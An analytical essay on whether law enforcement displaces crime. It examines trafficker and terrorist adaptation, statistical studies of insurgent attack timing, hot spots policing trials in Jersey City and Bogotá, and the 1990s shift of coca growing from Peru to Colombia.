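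A blocked organisation's alternatives may also be poor. A smuggling route can depend on particular drivers, officials and buyers who trust each other, and even an organisation with money needs time to replace them.

This reply is only partly convincing. A joyrider has only his own second choice, but a firm can look for the best alternative available to anyone it can hire and move most of its business there. In a market, offenders who give up also make it more profitable for others to continue. Suppose the 100 offenders are drug sellers, and prices settle at a level that makes every second choice worth $50 a week more. Now 60 keep selling instead of 40, and the 20 best placed earn more than they did before the crackdown. Some offenders are also more adaptable than the theory assumes. The criminologist Geoffrey Barnes points to research that found them to be mobile and flexible generalists.

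On this view, if police close one of several similar routes, organised groups should move most of their traffic to the others, as car thieves moved to older cars. If police close all the similar routes together, groups should shrink, quit or accept slower and more expensive methods, and total volume should stay lower for as long as the pressure lasts and demand is steady. Police experiments at crime hot spots test this prediction for street crime, and airport metal detectors test it for offenders with much stronger motives. A group that quickly restored its old volume by an unfamiliar method, at no greater cost, would be clear evidence against it.

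## The case that pressure teaches networks, and who learns faster

Enforcement can also leave a network harder to catch, because its members learn from their losses. The political scientist Michael Kenney made this case in *From Pablo to Osama* (2006), which compares Colombian drug traffickers and Islamist terrorist networks with the agencies pursuing them. He describes a cycle of "competitive adaptation," in which police find a way to catch smugglers, the remaining smugglers change their practices, and the police then have to change theirs.

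Traffickers learn from failed shipments and from bribed officials who tell them about police operations. They keep these lessons in rules, such as never discussing business on the phone, and in routines that everyone in the group knows, but rarely write them down. In the 1980s, distributors had a standard procedure for handing cocaine to wholesalers that kept the managers on both sides away from the drugs and the money. Veterans pass these habits on through stories and conversation, so a group can keep its experience after the people who acquired it go to prison.

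Agencies get much of their information from intercepted calls and from traffickers who change sides. American investigators recorded conversations between Miguel Rodríguez-Orejuela, who led one of the largest networks in Cali, and his subordinates, and prosecutors used the transcripts to win several cases. Agencies can file what they learn and share it openly with each other. But Kenney thinks they fall into "competency traps", in which they keep using militarised enforcement without asking whether it can produce the results they want.

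### Why small groups decide quickly

In the looser networks that Kenney describes, a group often has one boss and no other managers. Even the big enterprises that journalists call cartels typically have no more than three or four levels of management. "Arturo", who ran a distribution cell in the United States, chose the buyers, storage houses and prices himself. He flew to Colombia every week or ten days to discuss problems with his superior.

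An agency usually needs approval from several levels of officials to change its methods, and it has to stay within the law. Romero Cevallos (2010), reviewing Kenney's book, adds that traffickers have the initiative and need less information. A smuggler needs to know one route that works, while customs officers have to find out which of many routes he is using. The agencies' advantages are force, money and the freedom to share what they know.

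A quick decision can still be a bad one, and small groups have little evidence to go on. A group that sends ten loads a year and normally loses 10% of them will lose two or more in about one year in four by chance alone. Its boss may then abandon a good route or decide that a loyal courier is an informer. An agency that sees hundreds of cases can tell a pattern from bad luck much more reliably.

### Learning or selection

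Surviving traffickers may look more skilled even if none of them has learned anything. *Drugs and drones*, a commentary from the American research institute Brookings, says that drug enforcement has tended to weed out the least competent traffickers and leave the most adaptable. This is selection rather than learning, in which a group changes its own practices.

A made-up example shows how strong selection can be. Suppose that 100 groups smuggle drugs, half of them careful and half careless. Each year, police have a 10% chance of breaking up each careful group and a 50% chance of breaking up each careless one. After two years, about 41 careful groups and 12 careless ones remain. The average group's yearly risk of being broken up has fallen from 30% to 19%, although no group has changed anything.

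However, only 53 groups are left, and none is better than the best were at the start. Sales may hold up if the survivors take over their rivals' customers. Learning, unlike selection, can make groups better than any were at the start, and a group can learn from a rival's arrest without suffering any losses itself. The difference also matters for policing, because concealing how police caught someone makes it harder for others to learn from the arrest but does not prevent selection.

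Researchers would have to follow the same groups over time to distinguish learning from selection, checking whether a group's losses fell after it changed a practice. A method that nobody used before the crackdown is also evidence of learning, since selection can only favour methods that already exist. Internal records of leaders discussing a failure and ordering a change would be stronger evidence. Changes in the average skill of all surviving groups are much easier to observe, but they can't show whether learning or selection was responsible.

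Kenney's interviews provide some of this evidence, because former traffickers could describe their rules and the reasons for them. But the traffickers also described selection within a network. "Homero" started as a courier and moved up to receiving other couriers in the United States. He explained that when a network loses someone there, to prison or otherwise, it needs a competent replacement it can trust. Arrests had opened positions for workers who had already proved themselves.

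The shift to smaller trafficking groups in Colombia is similarly ambiguous. *How the Weak Won the War on Drugs*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, links it to the decades-long conflict between traffickers and the state. Traffickers may have concluded that large organisations attract too much attention, or the police may have destroyed the large ones.

Islamic State's suicide vehicles offer clearer evidence of learning. The attackers die, so any improvement from one attack to the next has to come from the organisation. *Under the Hood* (2022) uses the group's internal documents and interviews from Mosul and Baghdad to trace how the group collected, interpreted and stored information from these attacks between 2014 and 2017, and how this led to design changes. But the group governed Mosul for most of that period and had its own arms industry, so this is weak evidence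 about what a network in hiding can do.

### Limits on what terrorist groups learn

RAND studied learning in terrorist groups for the US National Institute of Justice in 2003 and 2004. The resulting *Aptitude for Destruction Volume I* (2005), by Jackson, Baker and colleagues, examines what is known about how these groups learn and whether governments can use that knowledge against them. A second volume contains case studies of five groups, chosen to represent a range of organisations.

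Brian Jackson, who led the work, argues that terrorist groups don't acquire new capabilities automatically. He says they also have to develop the ability to learn, by gathering information, combining it with past experience and using it. Governments might therefore be able to disrupt this learning. A later RAND book, *Breaching the Fortress Wall* (2007), examined how four groups responded to defensive technologies. Their responses included changing their practices, adopting new technology, avoiding the defence and attacking it.

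Knowledge without practice is often not enough. The National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010) gives the example of the failed 2007 car bombings in London and Glasgow, whose plotters included medical doctors. Their education did not make them competent terrorists. If practice matters this much, arresting people before their first attempt both prevents that attack and denies them the experience.

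Learning from pressure can also work in the authorities' favour, for example when a group concludes from repeated failure that violence is pointless. Goerzig (2019), in *Deradicalization Through Double Loop Learning*, argues that researchers should study how groups change their basic aims and principles as well as their tactics.

### Roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan

The contest over roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan is often presented as a race in which both sides were learning. *The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, reports that about 86,000 bombs exploded or were found in Iraq between 2003 and 2009, and at least 21,000 in Afghanistan between 2001 and 2010. About 1,200 attacks in Iraq (1.4% of the total) and 440 in Afghanistan (2%) killed American soldiers.

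These percentages don't show who was ahead. A low share of fatal attacks could reflect good defences, faulty bombs, or bombs meant for Iraqi and Afghan forces or civilians. A better test would be to compare the monthly share of bombs that caused casualties with the dates when each side changed its methods.

The best-known quantitative study of the contest looked at timing instead. In the journal *Science*, Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011) reported that the time between early fatal attacks in a province could indicate how quickly later ones would follow. They give the mathematics in an earlier version, *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* (2011). A "fatal day" is one on which insurgents killed at least one member of the coalition forces in a province. If *τ*₁ is the number of days between the first two fatal days, the *n*th gap is approximately

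*τ*ₙ = *τ*₁ × *n*⁻ᵇ

The exponent *b* sets how fast the gaps shrink. If the first gap is 100 days and *b* is 0.5, the 100th gap is 10 days. If *b* is zero the gaps stay the same, and if it is negative they get longer.

Johnson (2011) writes in *Escalation, timing and severity of insurgent and terrorist events* that his team chose the term "progress curve" to avoid any explicit link to learning. Readers often call this a learning curve, and curves of this shape are common in manufacturing and surgery, where people get faster with practice. Here, the gaps might shrink because insurgents learned, recruited more fighters or received better equipment, or because the coalition made mistakes.

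Johnson and his colleagues' theory is equally neutral. They call the insurgents the Red Queen, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in place, and treat their lead over the military as a random walk. Each fatal day is like a coin toss that moves the lead up or down by one step. After *n* tosses, the typical distance from the start is proportional to √*n*. If fatal days become more frequent in proportion to the lead, the gaps between them shrink as 1/√*n*, which gives *b* = 0.5. The value of *b* would stay near zero if the military matched every insurgent advance, and would rise to 1 or more if it didn't respond at all.

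The model has to leave out the provinces where the military was ahead, because they had too few fatal days to produce a curve. Only about half the provinces had enough. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this and treat it as a prediction of the theory. It is also a form of selection, since the curves describe places where the insurgency had already succeeded.

### The link between first gaps and escalation

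More surprisingly, provinces with a long first gap escalated faster. Across Afghanistan, the fitted values lay close to the line *b* = 0.91 log₁₀*τ*₁ − 1.25. The table shows what this line implies.

| First gap | *b* | 13th gap | 50th gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.09 | 24 days | 21 days |
| 100 days | 0.57 | 23 days | 11 days |
| 300 days | 1.00 | 23 days | 6 days |

Johnson and colleagues suggest that insurgents in different provinces were loosely connected because they faced the same opponent and copied successful tactics from each other. They add that when the coalition moved heavily protected vehicles to Afghanistan, its forces there began to operate much as they had in Iraq. If so, a military that standardises its equipment may make it easier for its enemies to share lessons. The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal.

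Critics suggested that the relation was an artefact of the data, which recorded only the day of each attack, so no gap could be shorter than one day. Johnson replies that 14 of the 16 provinces had at most two one-day gaps, and that removing them makes no difference.

His reply doesn't address another possible cause, estimation error. The first gap used to fit the line is an estimate, taken from the start of each province's fitted curve. When points are widely scattered, an error that makes a curve too steep also makes it start too high. Even if the provinces were all alike, such errors would tend to pair long first gaps with high values of *b*. In the table, the three curves meet at around the 13th gap, as they would if provinces had similar gaps in the middle of their records and differed mainly by chance at the ends. Estimation error may not explain the whole relation, but it makes the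 relation less remarkable. The successful predictions are also less impressive, since the formula gives a 13th gap of about 23 days almost regardless of the first.

The Monkey Cage objects more broadly that the study covers a tiny and unrepresentative part of the violence. The study leaves out attacks on civilians and local forces, and bombs that soldiers found in time. Johnson and colleagues excluded non-fatal attacks because they happened almost every day, so the gaps between them could not shrink further. This choice is technically reasonable, but it makes the curve a poor measure of insurgents' skill. The post also criticizes the study for barely testing rival explanations.

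In Iraq, the gaps between fatal attacks also stopped shrinking and generally began to lengthen around the time of the American troop surge of 2007, so *b* turned negative. Whatever insurgents had learned by then was not enough to keep fatal attacks accelerating.

Similar patterns appear when the attacker is a state. *Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (2014) finds power-law relationships in the timing of drone strikes against opponents who, without air defences, could do little to stop them. So a power-law pattern in the timing of attacks can't be a distinctive sign of a weak group learning under pressure. The targets did seem to adapt in one way, using vehicles less after strikes on vehicles peaked in 2011.

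### Growth as a rival explanation

Groups may attack more often simply because they get bigger, even if no cell gets faster. Clauset and Gleditsch (2009) model this simply in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*. A group starts as one cell, which takes a fixed time to plan an attack. The attack brings in recruits, who form new cells that plan their own attacks at the same time. If each attack adds the same number of cells, the group's size grows in proportion to its number of attacks *k*, and the gap between attacks shrinks roughly as 1/*k*.

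They tested the model on 910 groups active between 1968 and 2008. The median time to the next attack was 124 days after a group's first attack, 35 days after its twelfth and 21 days after its 25th. The fitted exponent was 1.0, as the model predicts. The attacks did not become more deadly. A group's first deadly attack killed 6.7 people on average, while deadly attacks by groups with more than 100 previous attacks killed 5.1. That counts against the idea that experience makes each attack more effective, although some groups may not want to kill more people.

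Clauset and Gleditsch conclude that learning matters less than growth, because learning on top of growth should push the exponent above 1. This argument is not strong, because slower growth combined with some learning could also produce an exponent of exactly 1. Their size data are rough estimates of the largest size each group reached, so they can't show that a group sped up as it grew. Johnson objects that nobody has reliable counts of insurgents by province either.

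Selection could contribute as well. Only 23% of the 910 groups carried out more than ten attacks, so the later medians describe a small minority. If groups that attacked frequently from the beginning also lasted longest, the median gap between attacks would fall without any group speeding up. But Clauset and Gleditsch analysed the 131 most active groups by ideology and found that nationalist, religious and revolutionary groups all accelerated. The loss of short-lived groups is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

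Both of these studies find that violent groups tend to act faster as they go on, but neither shows that pressure taught them to.

### What secrecy costs

Even a group that wants to learn has to stay hidden. The political scientist Jacob Shapiro argues in *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013) that secrecy reduces terrorist leaders' control and efficiency. Leaders have to rely on operatives who may waste money or prefer more violence than the leaders think is useful. An ordinary organisation would deal with this through accounts, reports and regular supervision, but in a covert group these create messages and records that can lead the authorities to its members. Leaders who want tighter control therefore usually have to accept weaker security.

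The same measures slow learning. To learn from a failed operation, someone has to find out what went wrong and tell the people who will plan the next one. Kenney describes traffickers who deliberately prevent this. "Freddy", who smuggled drugs by sea for a large Cali network, knew only two people in his cell and never met the leaders. This limited the damage if he was arrested, but it also kept him from warning other cells about mistakes. Kenney accepts that highly compartmented networks have difficulty learning from experience. Family and friendship ties between cells partly make up for this, but the police can follow those ties too.

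Rodríguez-Orejuela chose control and reportedly managed every aspect of his business, including where to hide cocaine in boxes of frozen vegetables. This helped prevent careless work but required constant phone calls, which investigators recorded. His case fits Shapiro's argument well, although he ran the network successfully for years first.

Small groups can decide quickly but still learn slowly. A cell with one boss can change its route tomorrow, but it may never hear that another cell lost a load on the new route last month. Islamic State could keep careful records partly because it controlled territory. Enforcement that forces a group to hide can give it more reason to learn while reducing its capacity to do so.

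Defenders also sometimes win these contests. Brookings cites anti-theft devices, which greatly reduced car theft, and safe rooms on ships, which together with naval patrols greatly reduced piracy off Somalia. Competitive adaptation describes how the two sides respond to each other, and doesn't imply that criminals always adapt successfully.

### How long a route stays open

A simple formula, devised here as an illustration and not taken from the literature, shows what it means for one side to be faster. Suppose that smugglers use one route at a time. The agency takes a time *r*, its response time, to notice the route and close it. The smugglers then take a time *p*, their replacement time, to find another that works. Each cycle lasts *r* + *p*, and a route is open for *r* of it, so

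share of time open = *r* / (*r* + *p*)

With a response time of 18 months and a replacement time of 6 months, a route is open 75% of the time.

| Case | Response time | Replacement time | Share open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 18 months | 6 months | 75% |
| Both sides 1,000 times faster | 13 hours | 4.4 hours | 75% |
| Response time halved | 9 months | 6 months | 60% |
| Replacement time halved | 18 months | 3 months | 86% |
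| Only the smugglers 1,000 times faster | 18 months | 4.4 hours | 99.97% |

The share of time the route stays closed depends only on the ratio of the smugglers' replacement time to the agency's response time. Speeding up both sides equally doesn't change that share, and doubling the replacement time raises it as much as halving the response time. To keep the route closed more than half the time, the agency has to respond faster than the smugglers can find a replacement.

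The formula leaves out a lot. Smugglers often use several routes at once. With two independent routes, each open 75% of the time, at least one is open 94% of the time. Smugglers may also start looking for a replacement before they lose the current route, which could eliminate the gap.

Other omitted factors favour the agency. Replacement routes may be worse than the ones they replace. If each can carry 20% less than the last, after three closures smugglers can move only about half as much while a route is open. They may also lose people or equipment in each closure, so more frequent closures would hurt them more even if a route were still open 75% of the time. A shipment that takes a week cannot use a route that is open for only 13 hours.

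The formula also treats both times as fixed, whereas Kenney's theory is about how they change. Suppose the smugglers learn enough from each closure to cut their replacement time by a tenth, while the agency learns nothing. After ten closures, the replacement time has fallen from six months to about two, and a route is open 90% of the time. If the agency also cuts its response time by a tenth at each closure, the share of time a route is open stays at 75%.

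## Does crime move when police concentrate on one place?

The best evidence on displacement comes from street crime, because researchers can run experiments that randomly assign where police go. Most of these experiments test hot spots policing, in which a department concentrates on the few corners, blocks or addresses with the most crime.

Suppose a city has 100 hot spots and a lottery picks 50 of them for extra patrols. The difference in crime between those 50 and the rest estimates the direct effect of the patrols. To look for displacement, researchers compare the streets around the patrolled hot spots with the streets around the others. The lottery also decided which of these streets had extra police nearby, so the two sets should otherwise be alike. More crime around the patrolled hot spots suggests displacement, and less suggests a diffusion of benefits.

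The design works best when the hot spots are far apart, so that displaced crime doesn't end up in the control group.

### Jersey City

Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues (2010), in *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study*, describe what they believe was the first study to make displacement its main outcome. The researchers chose places in Jersey City, New Jersey, where displacement would be easy to see, rather than running a randomised trial.

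Each site had to have a lot of crime in a small area. The streets around it needed enough crime for a fall to show, but not so much that a rise would go unnoticed. The researchers ruled out sites next to physical barriers. They looked for crimes that bring in money, assuming that people who needed the income would feel pressure to continue. They chose a drug and violent crime site around Storms Avenue and a prostitution site around Cornelison Avenue. They dropped a third site, chosen for burglary, because police did not consistently carry out the plan there.

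At Storms Avenue, nine narcotics officers worked an area that previously had two. Prosecutors fast-tracked cases against 21 repeat violent offenders and tried to keep them in jail before trial. At Cornelison Avenue, two full-time officers patrolled and arrested prostitutes, while undercover policewomen caught clients in seven operations. Workers fenced off a wooded area, and community groups offered drug treatment and social services.

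The researchers drew two catchment areas around each target, one covering the adjoining blocks and the other further out. Police gave these areas no extra attention, and project officers had to justify any arrest they made there. Before, during and after the operations, twelve trained observers carried out about 6,100 observations, each covering a single block for 20 minutes.

| Activity observed | Fall in target area | Fall in catchment areas |
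|---|---|---|
| Prostitution | Almost 70% in the first month | 38–64%, depending on area and period |
| Drug activity | 55% in the first month | 33–80%, none significant at the 5% level |
| Disorder at the drug site | 48–62%, depending on period | 43–64%, depending on area and period |

The catchment figures for prostitution and drugs allow for citywide trends, which the researchers estimated from calls to the police. They had no comparison sites because they could find no reasonable match in the city and observation was expensive. With only two sites, a local factor could have caused part of the fall. But activity fell in all four catchment areas, so it is unlikely that most of the activity at the two sites had moved there.

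The observers could count only what happened on the street. Some prostitutes began arranging dates with clients in advance to avoid the police, which the observers would have recorded as a fall in prostitution. Residents may have been better off, but prostitution probably fell by less than the table shows.

### Why offenders stayed

The researchers also interviewed 47 people arrested at the prostitution site and 51 arrested at the drug site. Most lived near where they worked and felt safer among people they knew. Drug sellers also feared violence if they moved into an area where others already sold drugs because, as one explained, "it ain't your turf."

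Only three prostitutes and six drug offenders said they had moved, and the places they chose never became very busy. These numbers probably understate movement. Police had arrested all the interviewees inside the target areas, so anyone who left early and stayed away was unlikely to be interviewed. Weisburd and colleagues report the three prostitutes as 9.7%, which implies a total of about 31 people rather than all 47.

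The interviews suggest two reasons why crime fell in the catchment areas too. Some offenders who had worked in both places were in jail or had given up prostitution. Others didn't know where the operation ended or how long it would last, and behaved as if it covered the neighbouring blocks, as the English schoolchildren did with the cameras on buses. The first reason depends on arrests, so extra patrols that arrest nobody may not reduce crime nearby in the same way.

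### What the reviews found

Reviews of many studies mostly agree with the Jersey City result. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) found 44 eligible studies for *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*. Only 16 had the before-and-after figures for treated, control and catchment areas needed for a meta-analysis, which combines separate results into an average. In those 16, crime fell significantly in the treated areas. The average change in the catchment areas leaned towards diffusion but was not significantly different from zero.

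The largest systematic review, *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019), published by the Campbell Collaboration, covered 65 studies containing 78 tests, 62 of which showed noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder. The average effect was small but statistically significant. It was smaller in the 27 randomised studies than in the 38 others, which suggests that weaker designs exaggerate the benefit. The benefits of policing were more likely to spread to surrounding areas than crime was to move there.

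A study that measures crime only within one or two blocks of the policed area could miss crime that moves further away. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014) partly addresses this by reviewing 43 quasi-experiments, in which areas weren't randomly assigned, covering places larger than hot spots. In the 20 studies suitable for meta-analysis, the interventions reduced crime on average, with no significant displacement or diffusion of benefits overall. This is evidence against the idea that crime routinely moves just beyond the one or two blocks usually measured, although the lack of a significant change doesn't prove that there was none.

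In *Place-based interventions at scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) argue that these reviews overstate how certain the evidence is. The median hot spots study had fewer than 30 places in each group. Yet in a 2014 meta-analysis by Braga and others, eight of the 13 estimates for surrounding areas were so precise that chance would produce a result that large less than once in 1,000 times, which should be rare in such small studies. Blattman and colleagues suspect that many researchers treated neighbouring streets as independent evidence even though crime on them rises and falls together.

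This criticism matters because a meta-analysis normally gives more weight to results that look more precise. Counting studies avoids the problem but provides little evidence. Blattman and colleagues identified nine of the better hot spots studies, of which six reported diffusion and three displacement. If each study were equally likely to report either result, at least six of the nine would report diffusion about a quarter of the time by chance.

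The Campbell review also covers research only up to February 2017, and later trials have not all succeeded. In *The effects of community-infused problem-oriented policing in crime hot spots*, Taylor, Liu and colleagues (2022) report a trial that randomly assigned 102 hot spots in two American cities to standard patrol or to a programme in which police worked with residents on local problems. They found no main effect on crime, so there would be little crime to displace and little benefit to spread to nearby areas.

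### The Bogotá trial

Blattman and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in Bogotá in 2016, after a new mayor promised to concentrate police and city services on the worst streets. The city has 136,984 street segments, or stretches of road between two intersections, and 2% of them had accounted for all its murders and a quarter of other reported crime.

The researchers and police selected 1,919 street segments with security problems. They randomly assigned extra patrols to 756 of them and municipal services, such as rubbish collection and better lighting, to 201. Seventy-five segments were in both groups. For eight months, police spent about 169 minutes a day on each street with extra patrols, compared with 92 on control streets. The municipal work was less consistent, and residents hardly noticed it.

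In a city this dense, many untreated streets were close to a treated one. The researchers therefore divided them into those within 250 metres of a treated street, those 250 to 500 metres away and those further out. They found no significant difference between the two outer groups, so they combined these as the control group and looked for displacement within 250 metres.

Streets in the city centre would have been near a treated street in almost any lottery, and they might have had more crime anyway. To correct for this, the researchers weighted each street by the inverse of its chance of being in its group. A street with an 80% chance of being near a treated one counts 1.25 times if it is near one and five times if it isn't. They also simulated the lottery thousands of times to see how often chance alone would produce differences as large as the ones they observed. Without these corrections,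 displacement would have looked much larger and highly statistically significant.

Reported crime fell by 13% on streets with extra patrols (0.098 offences per street over the eight months) and by 18% on streets with municipal services. Neither fall was statistically significant. Together the two falls amount to about 101 fewer crimes. But the estimates for nearby streets add up to 914 more crimes, so the net effect is a rise of 813, or about 2% of the city's reported crime.

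| Reported crimes | Estimated net change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | +813 | −914 to 1,926 |
| Property | +990 | −316 to 1,941 |
| Violent | −177 | −894 to 347 |
| Homicides and sexual assaults | −60 | −176 to 56 |

All four intervals include zero. Blattman and colleagues conclude that the trial rules out a fall in citywide crime of more than 2–3%, but they do not conclude that the policy increased crime.

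The estimates for property and violent crime differ, though only at the 10% significance level. Blattman and colleagues suggest that motive explains the difference. A phone thief who meets a patrol still wants money and can try another street, whereas a fight that police prevent may not happen later or elsewhere. The mayor's office estimated that 81% of the city's homicides in 2015 arose from fights.

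This explanation is plausible and has some support from the patrolled streets, where violent crime fell by about a quarter and property crime by only 7%. But the fall in violent crime was not significant under other ways of modelling spillovers. Most of the estimated citywide fall in violence comes from streets near those that received municipal services. Residents barely noticed the cleaning and lighting, so it would be surprising if these services had prevented that much violence a few streets away.

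### How tiny spillovers cancel a visible gain

Each patrolled street in Bogotá had many neighbours. The trial counted 52,095 untreated streets within 250 metres of the 756 with extra patrols, or about 69 for each one. The extra crime per nearby street that would exactly cancel the direct gain is

0.098 × 756 / 52,095 ≈ 0.0014

This is one extra crime per 700 streets over eight months. A resident would not notice it, but would probably notice a sharp fall in crime on the worst street in the neighbourhood. A police commander who looks only at the patrolled streets could report a success even if total crime stayed the same.

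The trial's estimate was 0.017, or one extra crime per 60 streets, about twelve times the level needed to cancel the gain. Displacement is unlikely to explain all of that, because the estimated rise on nearby streets was nine times the fall on treated ones. Displaced offenders would have had to commit far more crimes after moving than before. Much of the difference is probably due to chance. When the researchers used the number of treated streets nearby, instead of whether there were any, the estimated effect of patrols on neighbouring streets became slightly negative and was indistinguishable from zero.

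Bogotá also added no officers. The extra patrol time came from other streets, which lost about a minute a day each. Blattman and colleagues consider this too little to matter, and think that new GPS tracking of patrols increased patrol time everywhere. But they estimate that an extra hour of patrol a day prevented about 0.1 crimes per street. At that rate, losing a minute a day would add one crime per 600 streets, enough to cancel the gain even if no offender moved. The real loss was probably smaller, since a patrol has less crime to prevent on a quiet street.

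Even this trial was too small to show how much crime moved. The confidence interval for the net change easily includes both zero, which would mean all 101 prevented crimes reappeared nearby, and −101, which would mean none did. Blattman and colleagues summarise their result as crime displacing nearby, but the data better fit the more cautious wording in their discussion, which describes little evidence of spillovers in either direction.

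The Bogotá and Jersey City findings are compatible. The Jersey City police put far more pressure on two small areas and took repeat offenders off the streets. In Bogotá, the extra patrols didn't increase arrests, so the people they deterred remained free to offend elsewhere. Blattman and colleagues also cite studies of round-the-clock policing in parts of London and Buenos Aires that found no displacement to other places.

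The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that street crime always moves to nearby streets, but it doesn't settle whether the average effect on those streets is good or bad. A department that works intensively on a few isolated hot spots can reasonably expect a net reduction in crime. One that spreads its existing patrols across hundreds of streets should expect a much smaller reduction, and should check thefts on the surrounding streets before claiming success.

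### Why the results say little about smuggling

Street offenders in these studies had reasons to stay put that apply less to a trafficking organisation. Jersey City's drug sellers lived near their corners and risked violence if they moved elsewhere. In Bogotá, most offenders were young people acting alone, and organised crime did not seem responsible for most street crime. A trafficking organisation can hire someone who already lives near the new route, or pay the group that controls it.

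*Hot spots policing in a high-crime environment* reports another Colombian trial, in Medellín, where gangs are powerful. Researchers identified 967 hot spots and randomly assigned 384 of them to six months of extra patrols. People felt safer in the short term and car thefts fell. According to Blattman and colleagues, an earlier version of the study also found fewer car thefts nearby, but no direct effect on property or violent crime as a whole. They suggest that police may have struggled to deter gang crime because of the gangs' local power. If so, patrols that displace lone thieves may not displace gangs.

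These trials' crime measures also miss much of what a network does. For nearly every offence except homicide, Bogotá's main data recorded a crime only if the victim filed a report at a police station. Buyers don't report drug sales, so a dealer could have moved to another street, or doubled his business, without affecting the results. The Jersey City observers counted street deals, but not deliveries to customers' homes. Neither study measured the quantity of drugs customers bought, which would show whether enforcement had reduced supply.

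Offenders who are already on the move can also switch routes more easily. Blattman and colleagues cite an experiment in India in which police set up checkpoints for drunk drivers, who took other roads. A smuggler with a loaded truck could do the same if he already has the contacts he needs on another road.

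## Do drug crops and smuggling routes reappear elsewhere?

Drug crops and smuggling routes often reappear elsewhere, sometimes in another country, but the extent varies widely. The balloon metaphor, in which squeezing one part makes another bulge, combines three outcomes that can change separately: the total volume of drugs, the places where people grow and move them, and the harm the trade does in those places. For example, enforcement can move the trade without reducing the volume, or reduce the volume while making the trade more violent.

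### The campaign against drug flights from Peru

The best-known case is the shift of coca growing from Peru to Colombia in the 1990s. During the 1980s, most of the world's coca grew in Peru and Bolivia. Colombian traffickers bought coca paste, a crude extract of the leaves, there and flew it in small planes to laboratories in Colombia that turned it into cocaine. The US government tried to cut this "air bridge" with radar, surveillance flights and help for South American air forces. *Squeezing the balloon?* (Friesendorf, 2005) traces the history of the campaign.

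American planners expected that Peruvian and Bolivian farmers would lose their buyers, coca prices would fall, and the farmers would give up the crop. Colombian laboratories would then run short of coca paste, so Americans would pay more for cocaine and use less of it.

In the early years the pressure was intermittent. In April 1992 Peru's air force fired on an American surveillance plane and killed a crewman, and the United States suspended its flights over Peru until September. By the middle of that year an estimated 20 planes a day were flying drugs from Peru to Colombia. In May 1994 the Clinton administration stopped sharing flight intelligence with Colombia, whose president had announced that the air force would shoot down suspicious planes. American officials feared that their staff would be liable for civilian deaths.

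The administration settled the liability problem in December 1994, and enforcement increased sharply the next year. Peru's air force, guided by American intelligence, forced suspicious planes to land or shot them down. Pilots charged about $30,000 to fly a load across the border in 1994 and about $180,000 by 1997. Between January and September 1995, the price of coca leaf in the Upper Huallaga, Peru's main coca valley, fell from $3 to $0.40 a kilo, and the price of coca paste fell from $850 to $100.

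Peruvian farmers then abandoned much of their coca, while Colombian farmers planted more. The table shows the US government estimates that Friesendorf reproduces, in hectares. His 1996 figure for Colombia may be a misprint for 67,200, but the trend is the same either way.

| Year | Peru | Colombia | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 115,300 | 50,900 | 166,200 |
| 1996 | 94,400 | 57,200 | 151,600 |
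| 1997 | 68,800 | 79,500 | 148,300 |
| 1998 | 51,000 | 101,800 | 152,800 |
| 1999 | 38,700 | 122,500 | 161,200 |
| 2000 | 34,100 | 136,200 | 170,300 |

In the second half of the 1990s, the area planted with coca fell by 81,200 hectares in Peru and rose by 85,300 in Colombia. The two countries' combined area fell by about a tenth up to 1997, then rose past its starting point. Cocaine consumption, prices and purity in the United States were fairly stable over the same period. A large share of coca growing had moved from Peru to Colombia, with little lasting effect on the volume of the trade.

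The campaign ended in April 2001, when the Peruvian air force shot down a plane carrying a family of American missionaries and killed the mother and her infant daughter.

### What moved the coca

Friesendorf argues that the campaign contributed to this shift but did not cause it alone. The United States concentrated its pressure on the Upper Huallaga until the mid-1990s, and growers elsewhere in Peru had little trouble. The trade had no centre that police could destroy. Pilots adapted quickly by flying at night, below the radar or in the shadow of airliners, and some rerouted through Brazil or along the Ecuadorian coast. Governments in the region were also weak. In the early 1990s, Peru's government did not control 80 of the country's nearly 400 airports.

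Selective pressure can't be the whole explanation, because the United States was very active in Colombia too. Colombian police sprayed coca from the air on an unprecedented scale in the late 1990s, and the crop still more than doubled.

Other events also affected coca growing in Peru and Colombia at the time. A fungus appeared in Peru in 1991 and soon destroyed an estimated 30% of the coca in the Upper Huallaga. The Peruvian state broke the main network of the Shining Path, a Maoist rebel group that had protected growers, and later began to destroy coca on a large scale. In Colombia, smaller groups took over the business as the Medellín and Cali organisations declined. Many of these groups had no planes to fetch coca paste from Peru, so they persuaded or forced local farmers to grow coca. Rebels and paramilitaries also gained control of more of the countryside, where they taxed the crop and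 fired at spray planes.

Prices help to separate these causes. A fungus or an eradication campaign makes coca scarce, which should raise its price. But the price collapsed in 1995, which suggests that the buyers had disappeared. The campaign against flights could explain this, but so could the arrest of the Cali leaders that year, and the price data can't show how much each contributed. The price recovered from 1996, partly because Peruvian and other buyers replaced the Colombians, yet Peru's crop kept shrinking until 2000. Eradication probably explains more of that later decline than the loss of the air bridge does.

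The timing also suggests that pressure on smuggling flights explains only part of the shift to Colombia. Colombia's coca had already grown from 37,100 hectares in 1992 to 50,900 in 1995, before that pressure was most intense, so traffickers were moving before 1995 and then moved much faster. Smuggling flights reportedly rose sharply when Peru suspended lethal interdiction for over a month from late November 1995, which is some further evidence that the campaign had an effect.

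The pilots' fees show why the campaign could move farms without affecting drug users much. In the late 1980s a typical load weighed between 800 and 2,500 pounds, so an extra $150,000 per load comes to roughly $130–410 a kilo. That is a large increase on paste that cost $850 a kilo at the start of 1995, and it gave traffickers a good reason to buy coca nearer their laboratories. But it is very little compared with the street price of a kilo of cocaine. Seizures near the source barely raise what users pay for the same reason.

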